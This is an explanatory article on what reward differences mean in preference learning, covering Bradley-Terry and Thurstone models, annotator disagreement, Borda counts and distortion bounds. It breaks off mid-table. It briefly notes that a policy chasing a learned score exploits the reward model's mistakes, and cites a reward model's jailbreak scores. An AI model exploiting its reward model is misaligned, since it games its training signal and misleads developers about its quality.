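# What reward differences mean in preference learning

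## What a reward difference is and three ways to read it

Preference learning is a way of training AI systems on human choices. People compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to give any output a numerical score. Developers use the scores to train the system, select among its outputs and decide which outputs a person should check. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous through ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model towards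 answers with high scores.

A reward difference, Δ, is the score of one output minus the score of another for the same prompt. Practitioners read Δ in three ways: as a forecast of how people will choose, as a measure of how much better one output is, or as a ranking in which only the sign matters. Because all three readings use the same number, it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

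### From choices to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's book of the same title) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from several language models. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and recommends checking a recent source. The person prefers GPT-4's answer. For training, this comparison consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. It contains no number and no reason for the preference, so the person may have cared about the correct name, the caution or the length.

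The reward model that learns from such records is usually a language model itself. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that produces a single number, the score. They run the model on the prompt once with the preferred answer and once with the rejected one, then adjust its parameters so that the preferred answer scores higher.

How much higher depends on a formula that ties scores to choices. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two scores, so that Δ = r(A) − r(B). The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

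P(A over B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ)

P(A over B) is the choice probability, the chance that a judge picks A. The logistic function σ is S-shaped and turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. In the book's chapter *Reward Modeling*, Lambert derives the formula from a simpler idea. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the reward is the logarithm of the strength, the formula above follows.

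| Reward difference Δ | Odds of choosing A | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Each extra unit of Δ multiplies the odds that the judge picks A by e ≈ 2.72. The gain in probability shrinks with each unit: starting from Δ = 0, the first three add 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. Negative differences mirror positive ones, so the judge picks A 73% of the time at Δ = 1 and 27% of the time at Δ = −1.

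Training minimizes −ln σ(Δ), summed over the recorded choices, where Δ is now the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 3 higher, the loss is about 0.05, and if it scores that answer 3 lower, the loss is about 3.05. Training therefore mostly corrects pairs that are in the wrong order.

The formula contains only the difference, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither Δ nor any predicted choice. Liu and colleagues state that only reward differences are identifiable from pairwise data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the added amount can also vary by prompt without changing the predicted choices, as long as both answers to a prompt get the same addition. An answer that scores 4 on a cooking question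 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on a tax question.

### Where the formula came from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. An observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer, and Thurstone used the proportion of judgments in favour of one specimen to calculate its distance from the other on a psychological scale. He called this scale "at best an artificial construct". Its origin was arbitrary, and its unit came from the spread of an observer's impressions of a chosen specimen.

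Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traced his interest to sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and can comfortably compare two samples at a time. The model's parameters represented relative selection probabilities. Others had derived the same formula independently; Ernst Zermelo seems to have been first, in 1929, for chess. In one of the original examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge picked diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons and the second picked it in seven, so the pooled result of 8 wins in 20 describes neither judge's preferences.

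In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce also derived the formula, starting from an axiom about choice. As Decision Science News summarizes the result, each option has a positive strength, and its chance of being chosen is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths of all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this method into modern AI training. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked the clip they preferred. A neural network learned a reward from these choices while the agent trained to maximize it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Thurstone had only built a scale, but Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to score higher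 on one, so the meaning of a distance on the scale began to matter a good deal.

### One difference, three readings

Suppose that 100 annotators compare outputs A and B, and 70 choose A. If this pair is all the reward model has to fit, training minimizes −70 ln σ(Δ) − 30 ln(1 − σ(Δ)). The minimum lies where σ(Δ) = 0.70, which gives

Δ = ln(70/30) = 0.85

This is the log-odds of 70%, or the logarithm of 70/30. The scores could be 0.85 and 0, or 5.85 and 5. In real datasets, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, annotators typically compare a given output with another only once, so a reward model has to estimate differences from similar pairs in its training data. In this example the count is known, and the only question is what the 0.85 means. The answer affects what we can say about a second pair, C and D, from a different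 prompt, with Δ = 1.7.

On the probability reading, a reward difference of 0.85 means that another annotator from the same pool, asked in the same way, has a 70% chance of answering "A". Christiano and colleagues explain differences in their learned reward this way, as estimates of the probability that a human will choose one clip over the other. For the second pair, the predicted odds are about 5.5 to 1, so roughly 85 annotators in 100 should choose C. Anyone can check this prediction by asking 100 people, but it doesn't measure how much those people care.

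The strength reading treats 0.85 as an amount of value. On this reading, A is better than B by 0.85 units and C is better than D by 1.7, so improving D to C is worth exactly twice as much as improving B to A. A developer who could repair only one of the two prompts should repair the second. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, state explicitly that an improvement with a reward difference of 5 is worth exactly five improvements with a difference of 1. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) has a related aim. It uses annotators' records of how strongly they prefer an answer to learn a difference with the right sign and a size that reflects the degree of preference.

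Under the order reading, we learn only that A ranks above B and C ranks above D, not which gap is larger. Suppose the four scores are B = 0, A = 0.85, D = 1 and C = 2.7, so that the gap between A and B is 0.85 and the gap between C and D is 1.7. Replacing each score with its square root gives 0, 0.92, 1 and 1.64. The order of all four outputs is the same, but the first gap is now 0.92 and the second is 0.64. Sun and colleagues argue that the order reading is sufficient in practice because a reward model's job is to identify the good response. For that, it need only match the true reward up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change of numbers that preserves their order.

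The probability and strength readings are the easiest to confuse because differences add up under both. If A scores 0.85 above B, and B scores 0.85 above another output E, then A scores 1.7 above E. Under the strength reading, that 1.7 is the sum of two equal improvements. Under the probability reading, it is a prediction about a comparison between A and E that nobody has run yet, and the prediction may be wrong.

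Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which the reward difference Δ predicts choices well but is a poor measure of what is at stake. In one pair, the answers are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In another, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the choice rates, and therefore the Bradley-Terry differences, are about equal. Yet hardly anybody would call the two improvements equally important.

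Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens whose perceived excellence fluctuates by different amounts. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although one of these gaps on the psychological scale is 1.5 times as large as the other. Inferring strength of preference from choice rates therefore requires an assumption about how judgments fluctuate, and the Bradley-Terry formula includes one. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning strength of preference, evaluates reward models with separate scores for predicting held-out choices and for recovering the distances between the underlying utilities.

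### What kind of scale

The terms for describing this disagreement come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946). For any set of measurements, Stevens asks how much one can change the numbers without losing the information they represent.

Mineral hardness is a classic example of an ordinal scale. Only the order of the numbers has meaning, so they can be changed in any way that keeps harder minerals above softer ones. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is an interval scale. You can multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant, which is how you convert between the two. The conversion preserves ratios of differences. The step from 20 to 40 °C is twice the step from 10 to 20 °C, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18). The conversion does not preserve ratios of the temperatures themselves, which is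 why 40 °C is not "twice as hot" as 20 °C.

The order reading treats reward scores as ordinal, and the strength reading treats them as an interval scale. On the strength reading, the size of a difference is meaningful only relative to other differences, as in the claim that one improvement is twice as large as another. "Better by 0.85 units" means nothing by itself, because multiplying every score by ten would change the 0.85 to 8.5 and leave the ratio between improvements the same.

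The probability reading fits neither class. Adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, but multiplying the scores does not. Doubling every score, for example, raises a 70% probability that A is preferred to B to about 85%. The unit is therefore fixed as the log-odds. Before training the agent, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation. Shifting the mean doesn't affect the probabilities. Changing the spread preserves the order and the ratios of differences, but differences between the rescaled rewards are in general no longer log-odds, so applying σ to them no longer gives the right probabilities.

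A developer cannot simply stipulate what type of scale the reward scores form. Narens (1981) observes that assuming a scale type for a variable implicitly makes empirical assumptions about that variable, and for rewards, those are assumptions about people. Stevens also warns that a mean computed from ordinal numbers is wrong to the extent that the steps between them are unequal. This warning applies to reinforcement learning because it maximizes an average reward.

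### Elo ratings as an honest case

Chess players use a scale of this kind, the Elo system, and mostly read it correctly. The difference between two Elo ratings is defined in terms of expected results. Leaving draws aside, a player who leads by d points has a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is about 64% for a lead of 100 points, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400. This is the Bradley-Terry curve in other units, with one unit of Δ equal to about 174 Elo points. In the running example, output A leads output B by 147 Elo points.

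Few people would say that a 200-point lead in chess rating means twice as much superiority as a 100-point lead, except in terms of results. Two players can have the same rating even if one wins by building up small advantages and the other by dramatic attacks. No one attaches meaning to the zero either, since the federation could add 1,000 to every rating without changing the differences between players.

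Christiano and colleagues explain their reward by comparing it to Elo ratings. The comparison fits the formula but not the data. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from different language models. It had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so the average model was in over 26,000 comparisons. In reward modeling, each answer to each prompt is the equivalent of a player, and most answers are compared only once.

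### Two facts about training

Once the scores exist, developers use them to train the policy, which is the model in training seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. They do not simply maximize the reward. A policy that is free to chase a learned score tends to drift away from sensible text and exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the usual objective subtracts a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a reference model. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that does best on this objective:

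π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the probability of output y under the reference model, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Z is the same for every output to a given prompt. Divide the expression for A by the expression for B and it cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp(Δ/β)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A to B by exp(Δ/β). If the reference model produces A and B equally often and β is 1, then Δ = 0.85 gives odds of 70 to 30, the same split as among the annotators. A smaller β gives longer odds for the same Δ. The policy depends on the size of Δ as well as its sign, so the square-root transformation from the order reading would produce a different policy even though it preserves every ranking. Sun and colleagues' argument that order is enough holds when one uses a reward model to pick the best of several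 finished outputs, but it does not apply to the best policy described here.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the formula backwards. If a reward determines a best policy, then a policy also determines the reward for which it would be best:

r(y) = β ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible output. But it is the same for A and B, so it disappears from the difference:

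Δ = β ln[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β ln[π(B) / π_ref(B)]

DPO puts this Δ into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The quantity β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the implicit reward of an output. It measures how much training has changed the output's probability relative to the reference model, so it can be high even for an output that the policy almost never produces. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.1% and B a probability of 10%, and training doubles A's probability and halves B's. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward difference is 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14 in favour of A, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a 53% chance that a judge picks A. The policy still produces B 25 times as often as A. For the implicit difference to reach 0.85, as in the running example, training would have to multiply the reference model's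 odds of A over B by nearly 5,000.

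## Deciding whose choices the probability describes

Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose A over B, so the fitted reward difference Δ is 0.85. The meaning of this number depends on why the other 30 chose B. Each annotator might find the two answers close and pick A with a probability of 70% on any given day. Or the annotators might disagree, with 70% always picking A and the rest always picking B. Or they might not know which answer is correct. For example, if A and B name different men as the South African president, as in the PRISM example, and nobody looks it up, 70% might guess right. The 100 records and Δ would be the same in all three cases.

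If everyone wavers, 0.85 is the log-odds that an individual annotator picks A next time. Given an assumption about how judgments fluctuate, it is also the gap between the answers in that person's own estimation. Thurstone had this situation in mind, since his law applies fundamentally to a single observer. If people disagree, each annotator's own log-odds are very large in one direction or the other, and 0.85 only reflects who is in the pool. Hiring different people changes the number, although no one has changed their mind. If the annotators are guessing, 0.85 measures how hard the fact is to guess. Giving them a search engine would raise it without making answer A any more correct.

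| Why choices split 70–30 | Same person, asked again | Expert check | What Δ = 0.85 describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 58% repeat their choice | Finds no fact at issue | Each person's odds of picking A |
| People disagree | 100% repeat it | Finds no fact at issue | The make-up of the pool |
| Annotators guess a fact | 58% to 100%, depending on whether they stick to their guess | Settles the pair | How hard the fact is to guess |

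### Which data separate the three

More annotators per pair do not help on their own. A thousand people would pin down the 70% more precisely, and that is all. What helps is to ask many people and to ask some of them twice. If annotator i picks A with probability pᵢ, and the two answers are independent, the share of annotators who give the same answer both times is

repeat agreement = 1 − 2p̄(1 − p̄) + 2 Var(pᵢ)

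where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ, here 0.70. If everyone wavers equally, the variance is zero and the agreement is 58%. Two fixed camps give the largest possible variance, 0.21, and an agreement of 100%. Anything in between points to a mixture.

Few preference datasets contain such repeats. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Someone who picks a favourite 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), which corresponds to a Δ of about 1.4 within one person. This estimate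 is rough because only ten people repeated the comparisons, and some of the mismatches may have been verdicts of "about the same" rather than reversals.

Not all wavering reflects a weak preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that an annotator has a weak preference if they pick A in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind. But one annotator in the PRISM dataset rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a one-line greeting, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, and it is hard to believe they had any preference to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who hold no opinion, and 14 as preferences that the annotator constructed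 on the spot. The classification rests largely on whether the content gave any basis for a preference, so another reader might classify some cases differently.

Inconsistent annotators can also differ from consistent ones in what they choose. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A model that treats inconsistency as symmetric noise around a shared score would not capture this difference.

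Repeat tests also can't separate taste from ignorance. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them, and so will one who is confidently wrong about the president. Somebody has to check the fact, or establish that the comparison doesn't depend on one. The result affects how developers should clean their labels. If the annotators are guessing a fact, are right more often than not and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is a sensible way to find the correct answer, but if they disagree about taste, the vote discards the preferences of 30% of them.

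### When people disagree by different amounts

Suppose that people do disagree, and that we somehow know how much each of them cares. The 70% prefer A by 1 unit and the 30% prefer B by 5. The average difference in value is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8

so B is better by 0.8 on average. The fitted Δ is still 0.85 in favour of A, because each person contributes one choice however much they care.

Even if each person chooses probabilistically, following their own Bradley-Terry model, the pooled choices don't recover the average reward difference. The majority picks A 73% of the time and the minority 0.7% of the time, so A is chosen 51% of the time overall. That gives a Δ of about 0.06, which still favours A, although B leads by 0.8 on average. The logistic curve is nearly flat at 5 units, so stronger preferences barely change the choice probabilities. If the minority preferred B by 50 units instead,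 A's share would stay at 51% while B's average lead rose to 14.3. The averages also assume that one person's unit is worth as much as another's, which can't be checked from comparisons.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that, unless the link function is linear, two populations can have identical choice rates but different average values, even with only two outputs. For example, a 50% choice rate could come from a population that is indifferent or from one split evenly between strong opposite preferences.

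*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical case with the same structure. A company asks users of its college-admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues call income hidden context, their term for anything that influences the choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and the noise in their judgment that day, so the term covers both wavering and disagreement.

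### Why the other outputs matter

With two outputs, a pooled fit follows the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with more than two, it ranks them by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each output by its average chance of winning a comparison with the other outputs. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, each output's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. Because a higher reward score also means a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent, the order of the reward scores must match the order of the average win rates. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every output any score.

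Adding two outputs to the 70–30 split, one at a time, shows how this affects a reward difference. Everyone thinks the first, C, is worse than B, but the 30% who dislike A still prefer C to A. The second, D, is C in slightly different words, so people choose between C and D at random. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fit changes as follows.

| Outputs in the data | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Fitted Δ, A minus B | Predicted share choosing A over B |
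|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70% | 30% | 0.85 | 70% |
| A, B, C | 70% | 65% | 0.16 | 54% |
| A, B, C, D | 70% | 77% | −0.27 | 43% |

In every row, 70% of people pick A over B, but the fitted difference shrinks and then changes sign. In the last row, the reward model predicts 43%, even though the true rate of 70% is in its training data. The third row differs from the second only by a paraphrase of C, which adds no information about A or B. Language models produce paraphrases all the time, and Halpern and colleagues list this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a known failure of standard Bradley-Terry training. One remedy they describe gives less weight to outputs that have many close neighbours, but someone has to decide which outputs count as close.

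In the last row the fit favours B, the output with the higher average value in the earlier example, but this is mostly luck. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda count is an output's percentile in each person's own ranking, averaged over people. The 30% put A at the bottom, below B, C and D, and the fit counts both outputs in between, C and D, as further evidence of how much they dislike A, even though C and D are practically the same answer.

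The pooled ranking sometimes matches the ranking by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does when people's valuations of each output vary around that output's average independently and with the same distribution for every output, except for some unusual distributions. Ordinary wavering may come close to meeting this condition. A dispute about one kind of answer, such as a refusal, does not meet it, because opinions about that kind vary more widely than opinions about the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

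### How much average value can go missing

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how large the loss can be. They define a training method's distortion as the highest average utility that any allowed policy could give users, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always matches the best allowed policy, while a distortion of 2.5 means that users may get only 40% of the average utility that policy would give them.

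In their model each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and picks x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). The number η sets how reliably people pick the output they value more. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the KL weight.) At η = 5, a user who values one output at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If each user contributes one comparison and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

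(η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

This is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.53 at η = 5, and close to η/2 for larger η. The loss is small when η is small because σ is nearly linear over the range of differences that can occur.

Their proof uses a population whose pooled choices split about 50–50 between any two outputs. In a numerical version with η = 5, one user in five values a special output at 1 and every other output at 0, while the other four value the special output at 0 and every other output at 0.1. The minority picks the special output over any other 99% of the time and the majority 38% of the time, so the average across users is almost exactly 50%. Every user is indifferent among the remaining outputs, so those comparisons also split 50–50. Nobody can tell from the pooled data which output is special, even though its average utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others.

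RLHF does worse than this lower limit. Without a restriction on how far the policy may move from the reference model, the policy always produces the Borda winner, and the distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most with η². With a restriction, the distortion can grow exponentially in η. Gölz and colleagues build a case in which most comparisons involve an output that the reference model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of accuracy on the two outputs that the policy can choose between. If developers also choose the pairs in a correlated way, so that some outputs are compared with each other more often than by chance, the distortion can exceed any bound that depends only on η. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

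Nash learning from human feedback meets the lower limit exactly. Without using scores, it looks for a policy that no allowed rival beats more than half the time. Its guarantee covers the population as a whole but, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out, not subgroups of users. All of these results are worst cases over imaginable populations, so they don't measure how much value any existing system loses.

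The problem comes from pooling different users' choices. If one member of the minority answers the same question many times, they pick the special output 99.3% of the time. That is a log-odds of 5, and dividing by η gives a utility difference of 1. A member of the majority picks it 38% of the time, which gives a log-odds of −0.5 and a utility difference of −0.1. With enough comparisons from one Bradley-Terry user, we can therefore recover all of that user's utilities, up to a constant that doesn't affect which output is best, so the distortion for that user is 1. If we had such data for everybody, we could average the utility differences and get 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 in favour of the special output.

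Repeating comparisons with one user only works if their answers vary in the way the formula assumes. If they always pick the same side, whether from a firm preference or because they remember their previous answer, we learn only the order of their preferences, however often we ask. Repetition also requires many comparisons, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that data from one user may be useless for learning another's scores. Halpern and colleagues discuss ways to learn more without as many repeats. Under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out what types of people are in the population and in what proportions. Asking for the best of three outputs can also help, and response times carry some information about strength of preference.

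### Contested pairs in real data

Siththaranjan and colleagues have a more modest proposal that needs only ordinary comparisons. Instead of one score per output, the reward model learns a distribution of scores. In the simplest version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 70% choice rate can now come from a small gap between outputs that everyone rates alike or from a larger gap between outputs that people rate very differently. A second version spreads probability over a fixed set of score levels. A wide distribution is a warning that something outside the input affects the choices, but it doesn't identify what.

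They tried this on a dataset in which half the labels favor helpfulness and half favor harmlessness, without marking which was which for the reward model. The outputs explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half, but only 53% on the combined data, so the method detected the conflict. It also offered some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. The version with fixed score levels ranked the harmful answer higher for 32% of them when ranking by the mean, but only 13% when ranking by the bottom percentile of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%, two points below the ordinary model's.

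Hidden context is usually subtler than two opposed sets of instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied everyday disagreement between annotators, using the individual labels from two datasets that had previously been public only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, and found that 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

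These counts alone can't distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within each annotator, since each annotator judged a pair only once. If four identical people each picked A 70% of the time, they would disagree on about three-quarters of pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the contested pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers, which an expert could in principle settle, contributed to 14% and 24%. This is decent evidence that much of the disagreement is a matter of taste, although having the same annotators judge the same pairs again would have been a more direct test.

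They then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset and recorded the average choice probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher. One set of models learned from the majority's choice for each pair and the other from every annotator's label, which has the same effect as a soft-label loss.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
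|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Contested | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

On MultiPref, the models gave the answer they ranked higher as high a probability in contested pairs as in agreed ones, and a slightly higher probability where annotators held strong opposite views. On HelpSteer2, the probability was a little lower for contested pairs. Using all the labels lowered the probabilities for both kinds of pair but did not create a gap between them. A developer who sees a predicted probability of 80% therefore cannot tell whether nearly everyone would pick that answer or the annotators are deeply split.

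Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model that also predicts variance can find the contested pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models, with a small Δ as the sign of a contested pair, scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Models trained with Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-variance method scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but they predicted individual choices much less accurately than the other models.

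Zhang and colleagues changed that training by allowing the scores of similar answers to vary together and by using the annotators' distinction between slight and significant preferences. These changes raised the AUROC to 0.62 and 0.58 and restored the accuracy. The best result on HelpSteer2, 0.65, came from a model that predicts the distribution of annotators' ratings on the five-point scale. Even that model ranks the wrong pair as more contested about a third of the time, so a developer who needs to know whether people disagree about a particular pair still has to ask several of them.

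## Choosing the formula that turns differences into probabilities

If 70 of 100 annotators choose A over B, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward difference of 0.85. That number depends partly on the answers and partly on the model's logistic function σ. Using the normal curve instead would give 0.52 from the same answers. The formula that converts a reward difference into a choice probability is called the link function. The unit a link uses doesn't matter, but two links can also give different ratios between reward differences and different predictions of how often people will choose A in a comparison nobody has run.

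### One picture, two formulas

Both classic models follow from the same picture. Each time a judge looks at an output, its perceived value is its score plus some random noise:

perceived value of A = r(A) + ε_A

The judge picks the output with the higher perceived value, so A wins whenever ε_B − ε_A is smaller than Δ. The probability of choosing A is the probability that this happens, so the distribution of the noise determines the link function.

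Gumbel noise gives the Bradley-Terry model. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and the easiest way to produce it is to take an exponential waiting time T, such as the time until an alarm goes off at random, and compute −ln T. Adding r to −ln T gives −ln(T·e^−r), which is what we would get from an alarm that runs e^r times as fast. So the output with the higher perceived value is the one whose alarm rings first. A's alarm rings at rate e^r(A) and B's at rate e^r(B), and the chance that A's rings first is A's share of the combined rate:

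P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(Δ)

Normal noise gives the Thurstone model. If the noise on A has standard deviation s_A and the noise on B has s_B, and the two are independent, then their difference is also normal and its variance is s_A² + s_B². Hence

P(A over B) = Φ(Δ / √(s_A² + s_B²))

with Φ, as before, for the cumulative normal distribution.

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from assuming Gumbel noise in judges' impressions, but nobody chose that assumption because the impressions looked Gumbel. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of the formula, several of which start from a convenient property. One such property is that odds multiply along a chain, so if the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they are 9 to 1 for A over C. This is a good reason to like the formula,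 but it isn't evidence that people's judgments follow it.

The normal curve is slightly better justified. For a single observer, Thurstone defined the spacing of the scale so that impressions of a specimen are normally distributed. He thought experiments could test this, because a spacing that gives a normal distribution for one specimen should also do so for its neighbours. For a group of judges, he admitted that normality was an assumption, and that it was safe only if the group isn't split by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen. Annotators who disagree about refusals or length are split in this way.

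Both formulas belong to a family of links proposed by the statistician Hal Stern. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) describes this family as a game in which two players score points at random, at rates e^r(A) and e^r(B), and the first to reach s points wins. With s = 1, this is the race between alarms, which gives Bradley-Terry. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* entry also lists the Thurstone model as a member. We get it when s is very large and we rescale the differences to match, because the total of many random waits is close to normal.

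### Equal and unequal spreads

Thurstone set out five versions of his law. The simplest, Case V, gives every specimen the same spread, so the denominator is a constant that only sets the unit, and a single curve links differences to choice rates. Thurstone used one specimen's spread as the unit, so the gap that produces a 70% choice rate is 0.74. The figures below use the spread of the difference between two specimens' noise as the unit, so the same gap is 0.52.

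Equal spreads are plausible for lifted weights, where the cylinders all look alike. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* calls the assumption unlikely to hold for English compositions, which are much closer to what a language model writes. Suppose A scores 0 while B and C both score 1. The noise on A and B has a standard deviation of 0.5, but C is a strange answer that some people love and others find irritating, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then:

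- judges pick B over A 92% of the time, since Φ(1/0.71) = 0.92
- judges pick C over A 74% of the time, since Φ(1/1.58) = 0.74
- judges split evenly between B and C.

The same mean difference of 1 gives a preference probability of 92% in one pair and 74% in the other, so no single link curve can fit both. Under Bradley-Terry or Case V, two outputs that split the judges evenly must do equally well against every third output. A violation of that rule, as occurs here, is a sign of this problem.

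Finding the symptom takes comparisons among the same few outputs. Each output has a score and a spread, and one output's score and spread can set the scale's zero and unit, so n outputs have 2n − 2 unknowns. Each of their n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives one choice rate, so it takes at least four outputs to have as many choice rates as unknowns. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone worked out how to estimate the spreads and when to use them instead of assuming equal spreads. A typical preference dataset has two outputs per prompt, which gives one comparison for two unknowns, so any estimate of an output's spread has to come from similar outputs to other prompts.

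### How far apart the formulas are

With equal spreads, we can compare the two formulas directly. The last column is for a variant of Bradley-Terry with random answers, which we discuss below.

| Choice rate | Δ, Bradley-Terry | Δ, Thurstone | Δ, Bradley-Terry with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
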